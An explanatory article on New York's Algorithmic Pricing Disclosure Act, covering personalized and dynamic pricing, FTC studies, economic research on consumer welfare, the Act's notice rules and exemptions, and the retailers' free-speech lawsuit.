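# New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act and related laws on pricing by algorithm

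## How sellers use data and algorithms to set prices

New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act (the Act) is a consumer-protection law, section 349-a of the state's General Business Law. Since 10 November 2025 it has required sellers who set a price with an algorithm and a shopper's personal data to say so beside the price. Other states went further in 2026 and banned some of the pricing that New York only required sellers to disclose. Separate laws in New York, Connecticut and California deal with competitors who fix prices through shared software. Public debate often calls all of this "algorithmic pricing", a term that covers three practices the law treats quite differently.

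### Three practices

Under dynamic pricing, a price changes with conditions such as demand, stock or time. When the bars close on a rainy Saturday, a ride home costs more for everybody on the same corner, and the company can set that fare without knowing anything about the rider. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices unfair and deceptive business practices, gives a similar example in its *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026), in which fares may differ between adjoining neighborhoods because supply and demand differ.

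Personalized pricing means setting a price for a particular shopper using data about that shopper. For example, two riders on the same corner might request the same trip at the same minute, and one might see a higher fare because her past rides suggest she will accept it. Critics, regulators and many lawmakers call this practice "surveillance pricing". It has long been common in a few markets. The FTC notes that insurers and lenders have to consider the individual customer because the risk of serving each person differs. The current dispute is mostly about goods that cost the same to provide to every customer, where only customers' willingness to pay differs.

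In algorithmic price-fixing, competitors coordinate prices through software, instead of or in addition to agreeing directly. For example, two landlords across the street from each other might give their private rent records to the same program and both follow its advice on what to charge. Every tenant may pay the same rent, and the program may hold no data about any tenant, but the tenants lose the chance to get a lower rent by making the landlords compete.

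Shoppers can't easily tell these practices apart. A shopper who learns that a neighbor paid less doesn't know why. James (2026), in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*, lists several innocent explanations: a sale, the time of day, the location, demand, or the cost of providing the service. The difference may also come from a price test, in which a seller shows different shoppers different prices to see how sales respond. The seller may assign those prices at random, as the grocery-delivery company Instacart said it did in its tests.

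### From data to price

Much of the public record on how personalized pricing works comes from *Surveillance Pricing 6(b) Study* (FTC staff, 2025), which draws on documents from six companies that sell pricing tools or advice to other businesses. Many of its examples are hypothetical, but the documents give a fair idea of what the tools can do.

The seller first gathers data about the shopper. It already has some, such as her past purchases, birthday or loyalty account, and collects more while she browses. Tracking code on a web page can record her device, browser, language setting and internet address, from which the seller can infer her approximate location. The code can also record how far down the page she scrolls, or whether she highlights a product's name with her mouse. Data brokers can supply more. Software then merges these records into a single profile and links it to a browser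 cookie or to the email address she types at checkout. It keeps adding to the profile as she moves between phone, laptop and in-store kiosk.

Next, the seller estimates the shopper's willingness to pay, the highest price at which she would still buy. Sellers can't observe this directly, so they infer it from her behavior. In one of the FTC staff's hypothetical cases, a customer orders infant formula with the fastest delivery, and the retailer infers that she is a rushed parent who won't be concerned about the price. Sorting products from lowest to highest price suggests that a shopper is more concerned about price. Price tests are more reliable than these inferences. The seller offers randomly chosen prices, records who buys, and fits a statistical model of how the chance of a sale falls as the price rises for shoppers with different traits.

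With such a model in hand, choosing the price is a matter of arithmetic. Let *c* be what the item costs the seller, and let *q*(*p*, *x*) be the estimated chance that a shopper with traits *x* buys at price *p*. The seller looks for the price that makes

(*p* − *c*) × *q*(*p*, *x*)

as large as possible. Say the item costs $4, and shoppers with a certain profile buy half the time at $10 and four times in five at $8. Quoting $10 brings in $3.00 of expected profit per shopper and quoting $8 brings in $3.20. The seller therefore quotes $8, although some of these shoppers would have paid ten. It never needed to know any one person's limit.

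Sellers can charge customers different prices without changing the list price by sending a discount code to only some of them. FTC staff describe a pharmacy that could leave its regular customers out of a promotion, on the theory that they will buy anyway, and send the code to occasional buyers who might stop shopping there. The regular customers would then pay more than those who used the code.

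Last, the seller displays the result. A website or app can show each visitor a different price. An ordinary shelf label shows everyone the same price, so in a physical shop a personal price is more likely to come as a coupon or an offer on the phone. Some tools rearrange the products without changing their prices. In the staff's example, a new parent who searches for baby thermometers sees the expensive ones first. Each thermometer costs everyone the same, but the parent may well spend more. This practice, called steering, draws on the same profile as personalized pricing but falls outside its definition.

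### Who gains and who loses

Economists use "price discrimination" as a neutral term for charging different buyers different prices. They measure its effect on buyers by consumer surplus, which is the difference between the most each buyer would have paid and what they actually paid, added up over all buyers.

Suppose a seller has two customers for an item that costs it $4. Ana would pay up to $10 and Ben up to $6. If both must be charged the same price, the seller can charge $6, sell two and make a $4 profit, or charge $10, sell one and make $6. It charges $10, and Ben doesn't buy. If it can set a separate price for each customer, it charges Ana $10 and Ben $6 and makes $8. Ana pays the same as before, and Ben can now buy the item.

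Now suppose the item costs the seller $1. At a single price of $10, the seller makes $9 from Ana alone. At $6, it sells to both and makes $10, so it charges $6. With personalized prices, it makes $9 from Ana and $5 from Ben, for a total of $14. Ben still pays $6, so the seller's extra $4 of profit comes entirely from Ana, who now pays $10.

Personalized pricing can therefore help or hurt shoppers, and in this example the effect depends on whether the single price was too high for Ben. Even if it was, he now pays the most he was willing to pay, so his surplus is zero. He does better if the seller misjudges him and asks for $5. Dubé and Misra (2022), in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, point out that personalized pricing usually involves some misclassification of buyers, and that in theory it could leave buyers as a whole better off than the best single price would. No general theorem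 settles whether buyers gain or lose, so the effect has to be measured.

Dubé and Misra tested personalized pricing with ZipRecruiter, an online recruiting service that charges businesses a monthly fee. They first quoted randomly chosen prices to new customers and used the responses to train a model of demand. According to the model, the best single price was $327, compared with the $99 the company had been charging, and charging it would raise profit by 55 percent. Personalized prices would add another 19 percent. A second experiment, on a new group of customers, confirmed the predicted gains in profit. Total consumer surplus fell under personalization, but more than 60 percent of customers were better off, at the expense of those with the highest willingness to pay. The customers who benefited tended to be smaller firms.

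The buyers behind those figures were businesses rather than households. The comparison is also with a price of $327, more than three times the old one, so a customer whom the model would charge $250 counts as better off even though that is more than the old price. After the first experiment, ZipRecruiter raised its price to $249 for everyone.

*Personalized Pricing and the Value of Time* (Buchholz, Doval and colleagues, 2025) studied individual riders instead. It used data from Liftago, a ride-hailing platform in Prague where nearby drivers bid for each trip and the passenger picks a bid, often choosing between a lower fare and a shorter wait. From 1.9 million requests, the researchers estimated how much each regular rider would pay to save time. The most impatient quarter valued an hour about three and a half times as highly as the least impatient quarter. The researchers then simulated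 what would happen if the platform set the fares itself. Compared with one pricing rule for all riders, personalized fares lowered consumer surplus by 2.5 percent, although 62.5 percent of riders gained.

In both studies, most buyers gain a little and a minority loses more than the others gain. In the Prague simulation, market power reduced consumer surplus far more than personalization did. Consumer surplus fell by 36 percent when the platform took over price-setting from the competing drivers and applied a uniform rule, without using personal data. Buchholz and colleagues also tried a scheme that charged more for rides with a shorter wait, regardless of who was asking. It captured about two-thirds of the extra profit that personalization offered, and riders benefited. This suggests that pricing by wait time would be a decent substitute for a platform that had to give up personal data.

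Competition also limits what a seller can charge. If Ana can buy the same item elsewhere for $7, a seller can't get $10 from her, whatever it estimates she is willing to pay. *Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing* (2019) models a market where several firms sell differing versions of a product and shoppers decide what to reveal about themselves. In the model, a firm that learns it is not a shopper's favorite cuts its price to win her over, which limits what the favorite can charge. Under certain assumptions about how tastes vary, every type of shopper ends up better off than without personalized pricing. This result depends on shoppers controlling their data, and critics say they lack that control. The FTC cites another model, by Andrew Rhodes and Jidong Zhou, in which shoppers can do worse when only some firms in a market can personalize prices than when all or none can.

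The FTC describes this research as limited, and concludes from it that personalized pricing probably raises profits, helps some consumers while hurting others, and becomes less likely to help them as it grows more sophisticated. The last conclusion seems too simple. When Dubé and Misra simulated limiting ZipRecruiter to some of its data, customers as a group did worse in several cases with the cruder prices than with the finer ones. They did better still with a single price for everyone. A rule that only limits the data a seller may use could therefore leave customers worse off.

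### How common the practice is

Public evidence that sellers set individualized prices for ordinary consumer goods is limited. In August 2026, the FTC called the extent of the practice "not well understood". One reason to doubt that it is widespread is that the gains once looked small. Dubé and Misra cite an earlier estimate that Netflix could have raised its profits by only 0.8 percent by tailoring prices to demographic data. Their own result suggests that richer data and better models can raise profits by much more, but it does not show which sellers set prices this way.

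In an often-cited case from 2012, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the travel site Orbitz had found that Mac users spent up to 30 percent more a night on hotels than Windows users, and had begun to show Mac users costlier hotels. Orbitz replied that it did not charge people different prices for the same room. The case is good evidence that a seller used a crude sign of willingness to pay to decide what shoppers saw, which is steering rather than personalized pricing.

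The other concerns the retailer Target. In 2019 the Minneapolis television station KARE 11 found that some prices in Target's app rose when the phone came near a store, in one case by $100 for a television. In 2022 Target paid $5 million to settle a suit by California prosecutors whose complaints included this practice. The price displayed for the same product did depend on data from the shopper's phone, but the app appears to have switched from an online price to a store price that would have been the same for any customer there. Nothing in the episode shows that Target estimated what a given person would pay.

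The first official attempt to examine the industry began in July 2024, when the FTC ordered eight companies that supply pricing products and services to provide information. The agency used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand answers from businesses for a general study without suspecting anyone of an offense. FTC staff published their first findings in January 2025. Together, the suppliers had at least 250 clients, including grocers, clothing shops, car rental companies and online casinos. Several suppliers told clients to expect revenue growth of 2 to 5 percent, or margins 1 to 4 percent higher.

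These numbers show that a market for such tools exists, but not how many of the 250 clients personalized a price, because the tools ranged from targeting individuals to setting one price for a whole group of stores. Some suppliers objected that their products were not for individualized pricing at all. The revenue figures are sales claims. The staff wrote that they were still studying how the tools affect the prices shoppers pay.

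The commissioners voted 3–2 to release the document, according to the FTC's announcement. Ferguson (2025), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, joined by his fellow Republican Melissa Holyoak, objected that the outgoing Democratic majority was rushing to publish early impressions before the change of president. He complained of "hypothetical use cases rather than robust factual findings", and worried that companies would cooperate less if the agency published damaging material before it had all the facts. He had voted to open the inquiry and did not oppose it. His point about hypothetical cases is fair, and readers who cite the examples of the rushed parent or the new parent's thermometer as real events have misread the document.

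Ferguson later became chairman. He closed the study and said that he would not release its full findings, according to *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay* (Smalley, 2026). The FTC (2026) then announced on 28 October that it had sent orders to nine companies that deal directly with the public: the airlines Delta, United and JetBlue, the ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft, the delivery services DoorDash and Instacart, and the retailers Target and Walmart. They must explain what data, tools and procedures they use to set prices, and the ride-hailing and delivery companies must also explain how they set their workers' pay. The agency now says it "learned nothing about actual pricing decisions" from the earlier study because the orders in that study went to middlemen.

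Several of the nine have publicly denied doing this. James reports that Instacart says it does not use personal, demographic or individual behavioral information to set item prices online. *FTC orders companies including Delta to turn over data on personalized pricing* (Wenk, 2026) includes statements from three others. Delta pointed to a 2025 statement that it has never used, and does not plan to use, fares that target customers with individual offers based on personal data. Walmart's chief executive, John Furner, wrote in September that a customer's income, shopping history or urgency will not change the price. Target made the narrower claim that it does not use personal information "to raise prices" for its guests, which would leave room for personal discounts. As with the pharmacy's regular customers, such discounts can amount to much the same thing as a higher price for anyone who doesn't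 get one.

The orders allege no wrongdoing. Each company has 45 days from receipt to answer, so the first deadline falls no earlier than 12 December 2026. The FTC has not announced when it will release its findings.

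## What the New York disclosure law requires

The Act requires sellers to put a one-sentence notice beside certain prices, but it doesn't stop them from charging different people different prices. The hard part is determining which prices need the notice.

### From budget proposal to law

Governor Kathy Hochul announced the plan on 14 January 2025, the same month FTC staff published their first findings on pricing tools. According to the law firm Orrick's *New York Governor Hochul proposes new financial protections* (2025), the plan would require businesses to notify online shoppers when they set prices from personal data, and to stop using data about protected classes, such as age and sex, to set prices.

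Hochul included the plan in her budget for fiscal 2026, and legislators introduced companion bills in March. The Business Council of New York State, in *S.3008/A.3008, Part X*, objected that the definitions were ambiguous. It linked everyday products to protected traits, such as prenatal vitamins to pregnancy and infant formula to age, and asked lawmakers to exempt financial services and insurance altogether. The final budget kept the notice but removed the restriction on protected classes, according to the New York State Senate's *Adopted Budget Report for SFY 2025-2026* (2025), and the enacted text exempts insurers and many financial firms. A seller can therefore use a shopper's age to set a price without breaking the Act, as long as it posts the notice, though New York's separate laws against discrimination still apply.

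According to Digital Policy Alert's *Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act was adopted by New York State Legislature*, the legislature adopted the measure on 7 May. Hochul signed it two days later. In *New York Algorithmic Pricing Law Enacted as Other Jurisdictions Weigh Controls*, Bershteyn, Lent and colleagues call it the first law to require a prominent notice of this kind.

The Act was due to take effect on 8 July 2025. On 2 July the National Retail Federation, a trade association, sued to block it on free-speech grounds in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025). The state's attorney general, Letitia James, agreed not to enforce the Act until 30 days after the court ruled, LexBlog reports. A federal judge dismissed the suit on 8 October, and the Act came into force on 10 November. James also agreed not to apply it to the months when it was on hold, according to Retail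 Insight Network.

Some sources give different dates. Public.Law's copy of the code, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 349-A*, still lists 8 July 2025 as the effective date. The New York Attorney General's *Brief for Appellee* (2026) wrongly dates the law's enactment to 2024.

According to Governor Hochul's budget memorandum, the aim was to make shoppers more aware of sellers that base prices on personal data. The retailers complain that the legislature passed the Act within two months of its introduction and held no substantive hearings. They count from the March bills, although Hochul had announced her version in January. They are right that the Act contains no findings about how often sellers personalize prices or what the practice costs shoppers.

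### When a seller must post the notice

The full text, which the New York State Senate publishes as *Section 349-A Pricing* (2025), is short. Apart from the exemptions, a seller must post the notice if the answer to all of these questions is yes:

1. Is the seller an "entity"? Any person, firm or other organization that is domiciled or does business in New York counts. The Act has no minimum size, so a one-person web shop has the same duty as Walmart.
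2. Is the shopper a "consumer"? This means a natural person who is seeking something for personal, family or household use, or whom a seller is soliciting to buy it. Business customers don't count, so ZipRecruiter could quote personalized fees to New York employers without a notice.
3. Does an "algorithm" set the price? The Act means any automated computation that uses "a set of rules to define a sequence of operations". It doesn't have to involve machine learning. A rule that takes 10 percent off a pair of shoes after three days in a shopping cart is enough. A shopkeeper who sizes up a customer and names a price is not using an algorithm.
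4. Is this "dynamic pricing", meaning pricing that "fluctuates dependent on conditions"? The Act doesn't list the conditions.
5. Does the algorithm use "personal data"? This covers data that identifies a specific consumer or device, or that "could reasonably be linked, directly or indirectly" to one. A shopper who never logs in or gives her name still has a phone or a browser that the seller can recognize.
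6. Does the seller advertise, promote, label or publish the price of a specific good or service to a consumer in New York, using data specific to that consumer?

The Act calls pricing that meets the third, fourth and fifth conditions "personalized algorithmic pricing". This term is broader than the FTC's description of personalized pricing, in which the price depends on how much a company believes an individual will spend. Under the Act, the seller's reason for using the data doesn't matter. The attorney general gives the price changes in Target's app as an example of algorithmic pricing, according to Insurance Journal's *New York Law Requiring Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Goes Into Effect* (2025). Her example fits the Act's wording because the phone's location is data about a specific device.

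The law doesn't require a notice for steering, because steering doesn't set the price of any product. The state's brief cites the Orbitz case as an example of Mac users "being charged more", but that isn't what Orbitz described.

Because the data must be specific to the shopper, a seller that trains its software on customer records may not have to give notice. Suppose a grocer analyzes a million past purchases, concludes that milk should cost $4.19, and charges everyone that price. The algorithm used personal data, but the grocer did not use a shopper's own data to set the price she sees, so on the natural reading it does not have to notify her.

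It is less clear how much the data has to affect the price. The law firm Proskauer, in *Your Data, Your Price*, expects much of the legal risk to depend on how broadly the attorney general interprets the phrase "uses personal data". In a price test, for example, a seller that assigns prices at random doesn't need to know a shopper's habits, but it may store her account number to show her the same price when she returns. Proskauer warns that price tests may fall under the Act if they rely on identifiable data, but the Act doesn't settle whether a stored account number is enough.

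A seller that owes the notice can't choose the wording. It must use these eleven words:

"THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA".

The notice must be "clear and conspicuous", which means it must appear on or near the price, in the same medium and at the same time, in lettering and wording that the average consumer can easily see and understand. A sentence in the privacy policy would fail because it isn't near the price. The Act sets no type size or color, and the state says in its brief that sellers have latitude over both.

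The notice must accompany every display of a covered price. The National Retail Federation takes this to include thumbnails, search results, "suggested product" pages, the shopping cart and advertisements on other companies' websites. Proskauer considers it an open question whether emails, text messages and phone notifications need the notice. The wording favors the retailers' broad reading, since an email that offers a personal price is plainly an "offer" or an "advertisement".

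Sellers also have to know which shoppers are in New York. The retailers expect to use location data to find out, so the law may lead some of them to collect a little more personal data. They could avoid this by showing the notice in every state.

### Exemptions

The Act exempts two industries, one kind of discount and one use of location data.

The act exempts any person or company subject to New York's insurance law or its regulations. The exemption applies to the company rather than the product, so an insurer apparently wouldn't need to give the notice even when selling something other than insurance.

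The disclosure law exempts financial institutions and their affiliates to the extent that they are subject to Title V of the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal law that covers the privacy of financial data. A bank's affiliate that sold furniture, for example, might still need the notice for those sales. The disclosure law separately exempts any institution that meets the definition in section 801(f) of New York's Financial Services Law. According to the retailers' complaint, the exempt firms include most banks, trust companies and credit unions.

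A seller also does not have to give notice when it offers an existing subscriber a price below the one in her contract for the same good or service. Suppose a customer whose meal-kit contract sets a price of $60 a week skips three deliveries, and the company's software offers her the next box for $45. The company does not have to give her the notice. The exemption would not apply if the software used personal data to offer $45 to someone without a contract, or $70 to a subscriber.

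The law's definition of personal data excludes location data that a for-hire vehicle or ride-hailing company uses solely to calculate a fare from the mileage and duration of the trip. A company that also raised the fare because of a rider's past trips would have to display the notice.

The retailers say this exemption also covers some local delivery services, but the text refers only to passengers' trips. A grocer whose software sets a delivery fee by the distance to a customer's home therefore seems to need the notice, though few shoppers would be surprised by such a fee. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8623-B* (2025), which would replace the notice with a ban, extends the exemption to delivery and couriers. The legislature passed that ban, the One Fair Price Act, in June 2026, according to EPIC's *New York Becomes Third State to Pass Surveillance Pricing Ban* (2026).

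The retailers see no logic in the list of exemptions. The New York Attorney General replies that insurers and financial firms already face their own disclosure rules, and that riders expect a fare to depend on distance and time. The Attorney General also argues that a subscription involves data about a particular customer from the start, so a notice beside a lower price would add nothing. This last argument is the weakest, because many other sellers hold data about their regular customers and must still include the notice when they offer a personalized discount.

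### Four cases

In their complaint, the retailers give the example of a bookstore that analyzes its sales records, finds the customers who like political thrillers, and offers them a special price on a bundle of new ones. If the store uses an algorithm to do this, it needs the notice. In its brief, the state counts purchase history as personal data, and the Act has no general exemption for discounts.

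Oddly, the law probably requires the store to notify only the customers who get the discount. Suppose the bundle normally costs $40 and the chosen customers can buy it for $30. They see the notice, but a customer the software passed over sees the $40 price and probably no notice, because the store set that price without using data about her. Likewise, at the pharmacy in the FTC staff's example, only the occasional buyers who got the discount code would learn that an algorithm was involved.

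A coupon for 10 percent off a whole order is harder to classify, because the Act applies to the price of a "specific good or service". A seller could argue that such a coupon doesn't set the price of any particular item, but that argument is weaker if the seller's app displays the reduced price beside each item.

A ZIP code counts as personal data when a seller links it to a particular shopper, by taking it from her account or inferring it from her internet address. The code alone doesn't identify her, since thousands of people share it. Both sides in the lawsuit agree that linked ZIP codes are covered. The retailers complain that the definition of personal data includes ZIP codes, and the attorney general's examples of algorithmic pricing include hotel rooms that cost more when booked from a high-income ZIP code. A hotel that uses software to set such a price must show the notice.

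The answer changes if the ZIP code is the store's. A supermarket in an expensive neighborhood may charge every shopper higher prices without using data about any of them. A website that shows prices for the store a shopper picks is a less clear case. Everyone who picks that store sees the same prices, but the seller may have saved the shopper's choice in her account.

A surge price based only on demand needs no notice. If a cinema's software raises the price of every remaining seat as a show fills up, that is dynamic pricing by an algorithm, but it doesn't use personal data. Duane Morris makes the same distinction in *New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act Is in Effect* (2026).

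It is less clear whether the Act requires a notice on surge fares for rides. The company uses the location of the rider's phone to determine which neighborhood's surge applies. The exemption covers location data used "solely" to calculate a fare from mileage and duration, not from local demand. Read literally, the Act could require a notice even if every rider on the same corner gets the same surge fare. That seems an unlikely aim for a law about individual prices. The current text has no exemption for using location data to assess local supply and demand, but the bill to replace the notice would add one.

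A loyalty club that uses software to choose each member's offers from that member's past purchases must give the notice, for the same reason as the bookstore. The subscription exemption probably won't apply, because it covers only offers below a price stated in the member's contract. The National Retail Federation says that some of its member companies have club agreements that state no fixed prices or discounts.

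It is less clear whether the law covers a uniform member discount. Suppose a coffee costs members $3 and everyone else $4, and the store's app recognizes a member's account and displays $3. An algorithm has used personal data, since a membership record is linked to a specific person. But the store could argue that this isn't dynamic pricing, because two fixed prices don't "fluctuate". The attorney general could answer that membership is one of the conditions on which the price depends. A printed shelf label with both prices is easier to defend, because the store shows it to everybody without using data about the person reading it.

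Lawyers disagree about how legally safe such discounts are. In their complaint, the retailers treat loyalty status as personal data and expect the Act to cover club discounts. Proskauer suggests that some businesses may move from individual prices to loyalty tiers to reduce their legal risk.

### Enforcement and penalties

Only the attorney general can enforce the Act. Shoppers can report a missing notice to her office, but the Act doesn't expressly let individuals sue, as the law firm Alston & Bird notes. The Act doesn't change any liability a seller has under other laws.

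If the attorney general has reason to believe that a seller has broken the Act, she must send a cease-and-desist letter before going to court. The letter must state the alleged violation, the steps that would cure it and a deadline. She chooses the deadline, and the Act sets no minimum. A seller that corrects its displays in time avoids court action under the Act.

If the seller continues to break the law after the deadline, the attorney general can ask a court for an injunction, on at least five days' notice to the seller. The attorney general must prove the violation but not that it injured anyone. Injury would be hard to prove if a shopper saw no disclosure, especially if the price was a discount. The court can also impose a civil penalty of up to $1,000 for each violation.

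The size of that penalty depends on what counts as one violation. The National Retail Federation calculates that a seller who displays one product to 1,000 customers without the notice risks a penalty of $1 million, or 1,000 times $1,000. The Act doesn't define the unit, however, and Proskauer lists four possibilities. Suppose a shop displays one price 1,000 times without the notice over five days, to 400 New Yorkers, and 50 of them buy the product once each. The maximum penalty would be:

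| Unit of violation | Number | Maximum penalty |
|---|---:|---:|
| Each display | 1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Each consumer | 400 | $400,000 |
| Each transaction | 50 | $50,000 |
| Each day | 5 | $5,000 |

The text gives some support to counting displays, because the seller must include the notice with each one. Even then, $1 million is the most the court could impose, and it may impose less or nothing. A case can reach court under the Act only if the seller has failed to fix the problem by the deadline.

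It is also unclear whether the court could count displays from before the letter. The attorney general can go to court only over a violation that continues, but the sentence on penalties refers to any violation that the court finds "has occurred". For a large retailer, this could matter as much as the unit of violation, because its website might display a product thousands of times before anyone complained but only a few times between the deadline and the day the retailer fixed the page.

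### What the notice leaves out

A shopper who reads the eleven words learns that the seller used data about her. She doesn't learn which data, such as her ZIP code or years of purchases, how it affected the price, including whether it raised or lowered it, or what other people paid. The retailers predict that many shoppers will assume the seller used something sensitive, such as race or income, to charge them more. The state answers in its brief that sellers are free to add an explanation. It also suggests that a shopper who sees the notice might compare her price with someone else's or turn off tracking cookies.

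Retail Consumer Products Law's *FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing* (2026) describes the federal proposal of August 2026, under which the agency would expect a seller to disclose that it personalized the price, on what basis, and with what data. New York's notice covers only the first of these, so a seller that posts only the required sentence could comply with the Act and still risk an FTC complaint.

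A shopper can't conclude much from a missing notice. The seller may be exempt, may be steering her toward expensive products, or may be ignoring the law. She may also be a regular customer whom the software left out of a discount.

The New York Attorney General argues that a seller can't always tell whether an algorithm lowered a price. According to the brief, Instacart has shown shoppers five prices for the same dozen eggs, from $3.99 to $4.79, and it is hard to tell which of them is the discount. That is a good reason not to limit the notice to price increases, but it doesn't explain why the bookstore selling a $40 bundle for $30 couldn't include in its notice that the price went down.

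## The retailers' free-speech challenge to the notice

In *National Retail Federation v. James*, the retailers argue that New York can't make a shop print the eleven-word notice. The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to silence people and also its power to make them speak. Businesses have some protection against compelled speech, meaning statements the law forces them to make, but sellers must still print many disclosures, such as calorie counts and tobacco warnings. The two sides disagree about whether New York's notice belongs in the same category.

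### Three levels of review

A court first has to decide how closely to examine the law. The most lenient of the three tests comes from a case about a lawyer's advertisement. Philip Zauderer, of Ohio, offered to represent women injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, and said clients who recovered nothing would owe no legal fees. He didn't mention that they could still owe court costs, such as filing fees. Ohio required lawyers to disclose this, and its supreme court reprimanded him. In 1985 the US Supreme Court upheld the disclosure rule. It reasoned that the Constitution protects advertising mainly because the information is useful to customers, so an advertiser has only a "minimal" interest in leaving facts out.

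This became the Zauderer test. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, must decide whether it applies to the Act. Its *DoorDash, Inc. v. City of New York* (2026) sets out that test and intermediate scrutiny, the stricter test for commercial speech. Strict scrutiny mostly protects political and other noncommercial speech.

| Test | Where it usually applies | What the law must do |
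|---|---|---|
| Zauderer | Required statements of "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about a seller's own goods or services | Be reasonably related to the state's interest, and not be unjustified or unduly burdensome |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Restrictions on commercial speech, and required commercial statements that fall outside Zauderer | Directly advance a substantial interest without burdening more speech than necessary |
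| Strict scrutiny | Rules about the content of noncommercial speech | Serve a compelling interest by narrowly tailored means |

The choice of test nearly decides the case because it determines how much the state has to prove. Under Zauderer, the Second Circuit has not required states to produce empirical data. It has upheld requirements for calorie counts on menus, labels on lamps that contain mercury, and notices about workplace rights in employee handbooks. Under intermediate scrutiny, the government must show that the law fits the problem, and judges can ask why an obvious, milder rule wouldn't work. The Second Circuit applied this test when it blocked a Connecticut law that made insurance claims administrators name a competitor of their own auto-glass shops.

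In one exception, the Supreme Court struck down a required notice in 2018 without deciding whether Zauderer applied, because the notice would have failed even that test. In another, the Second Circuit applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld a New York City ban on advertising in for-hire vehicles.

The retailers argue that strict scrutiny should apply to the Act, but they concede that the Second Circuit has never applied it to a required commercial disclosure. They raise the point mainly to preserve it for a later appeal. In practice, the choice is between Zauderer and intermediate scrutiny.

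### The complaint and the state's replies

In its complaint of 2 July 2025, the National Retail Federation describes the notice as a government opinion that pricing by algorithm is dangerous. It says New York may express this opinion itself but can't force businesses that disagree to express it. The retailers see these algorithms as a larger version of a coffee shop's loyalty card, and say the algorithms lower prices overall. Two of the studies they cite, on airline fares and restaurant delivery, are about dynamic pricing, which doesn't need personal data, so they are little help in judging the prices that require a notice. A background note for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development is more relevant because it covers personalized pricing, which it concludes often benefits consumers.

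The New York Attorney General replies that the sentence contains no value judgment, and that a shop is free to tell customers why it likes algorithmic pricing. The state compares the notice to New York City's calorie rule. Restaurants had objected that posting calories forced them to tell diners calories were important, but the Second Circuit rejected that argument because the city had a rational reason to draw attention to calories.

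The retailers also argue in their complaint that the notice is misleading. They predict that many, if not most, shoppers will wrongly conclude that the seller used sensitive data, such as race or credit score, to raise the price. Their examples are small businesses that sell products such as bug spray, grilling tools and backpacks. Several of the owners told the court that they had never used customer data to raise a price. On appeal, the retailers also object to the notice's grammar, arguing that "was set by an algorithm" suggests that machines rather than people choose the prices.

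The state answers that the notice doesn't mention sensitive data or higher prices. It doubts that anyone buying grilling tools would think the price depended on their medical records. The New York Attorney General's earlier brief, *Defendant's Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025), also pointed out that the retailers did not deny using personal data to charge customers different prices for the same goods. The small businesses' denials don't contradict this, since a discount for some customers leaves the others paying more.

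The retailers quote the Oxford English Dictionary, which defines "personal data" as information about an individual, now especially confidential information about finances or medical history. The state cites Black's Law Dictionary, which includes any data linked or traceable to a specific person. A general dictionary is probably the better guide to how shoppers will understand the term, but since "especially" doesn't mean "only", even the retailers' definition could cover a record of past purchases.

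The retailers also say the notice will push their own words off product pages, search results and small banner advertisements. The state replies that the notice is one sentence, in a size and style that the seller chooses, and that courts have upheld much bigger ones. For example, a federal appeals court in 2024 upheld tobacco warnings that left manufacturers about half of the package.

The retailers also call the Act's exemptions arbitrary, which matters because courts are suspicious of laws that favor some speakers over others. The state answers that the exemptions cover cases where customers would learn little from the notice.

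Finally, the retailers object that the legislature made no findings and held no substantive hearings, and that the only study behind the Act was the FTC staff's unfinished one. The state says it didn't need its own study and points to published examples. These include Orbitz, Target, Instacart's price tests, and research that found Amazon, Staples and the video-game store Steam varying prices by as much as 166 percent depending on the shopper's location. The Orbitz case was about steering, and Instacart says it assigned its test prices at random. The Target and location examples involve data about the shopper, but they don't show a seller estimating what a particular person would pay.

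### Judge Rakoff's dismissal

The state asked the court to dismiss the case before either side had gathered evidence. On such a motion, the judge decides whether the facts alleged in the complaint, if true, support a plausible claim. He doesn't have to accept speculation. Judge Jed Rakoff, of the federal district court in Manhattan, heard argument on 10 September 2025 and dismissed the suit on 8 October. The National Retail Federation's *Brief and Special Appendix for Plaintiff-Appellant* (2026) reprints his 28-page opinion.

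Rakoff first rejected the argument that the exemptions required intermediate scrutiny. The retailers relied on *Sorrell v. IMS Health*, a 2011 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law on the sale and use of doctors' prescribing records. The law barred drug companies from using the records in marketing but let others use them for other purposes. In Rakoff's view, that law threatened the free flow of information by restricting what certain speakers could say, whereas a disclosure rule adds information. He saw no sign that New York's exemptions disadvantaged any viewpoint.

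He then found the notice factual. A seller has to post it only when an algorithm has used personal data to set the price, so the notice is true whenever the law requires it. The retailers answered that a true sentence can still mislead, and cited a decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. California had required a warning that glyphosate, a weedkiller, was "known" to cause cancer. One expert group had classified it as probably carcinogenic, which was enough to trigger the warning, but most of the evidence suggested otherwise. The Ninth Circuit held that ordinary readers wouldn't realize that "known" had a special legal meaning.

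Rakoff found no such word in New York's notice. The retailers had not alleged that the notice departed from the ordinary meaning of "algorithm" or "personal data". He called their predictions about shoppers' reactions "entirely speculative". The business owners' statements didn't support these predictions, since they reported only what the owners feared customers might think.

The National Retail Federation's *Plaintiff's Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025) argued that the notice was controversial because it made retailers take sides in a public debate. Rakoff reasoned that people may disagree about whether shops should use personal data to set prices, but that doesn't make it controversial that a particular shop does so. He added that algorithmic pricing is hardly more controversial than abortion, and that the Second Circuit had recently applied *Zauderer*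 to a workplace notice about reproductive health rights.

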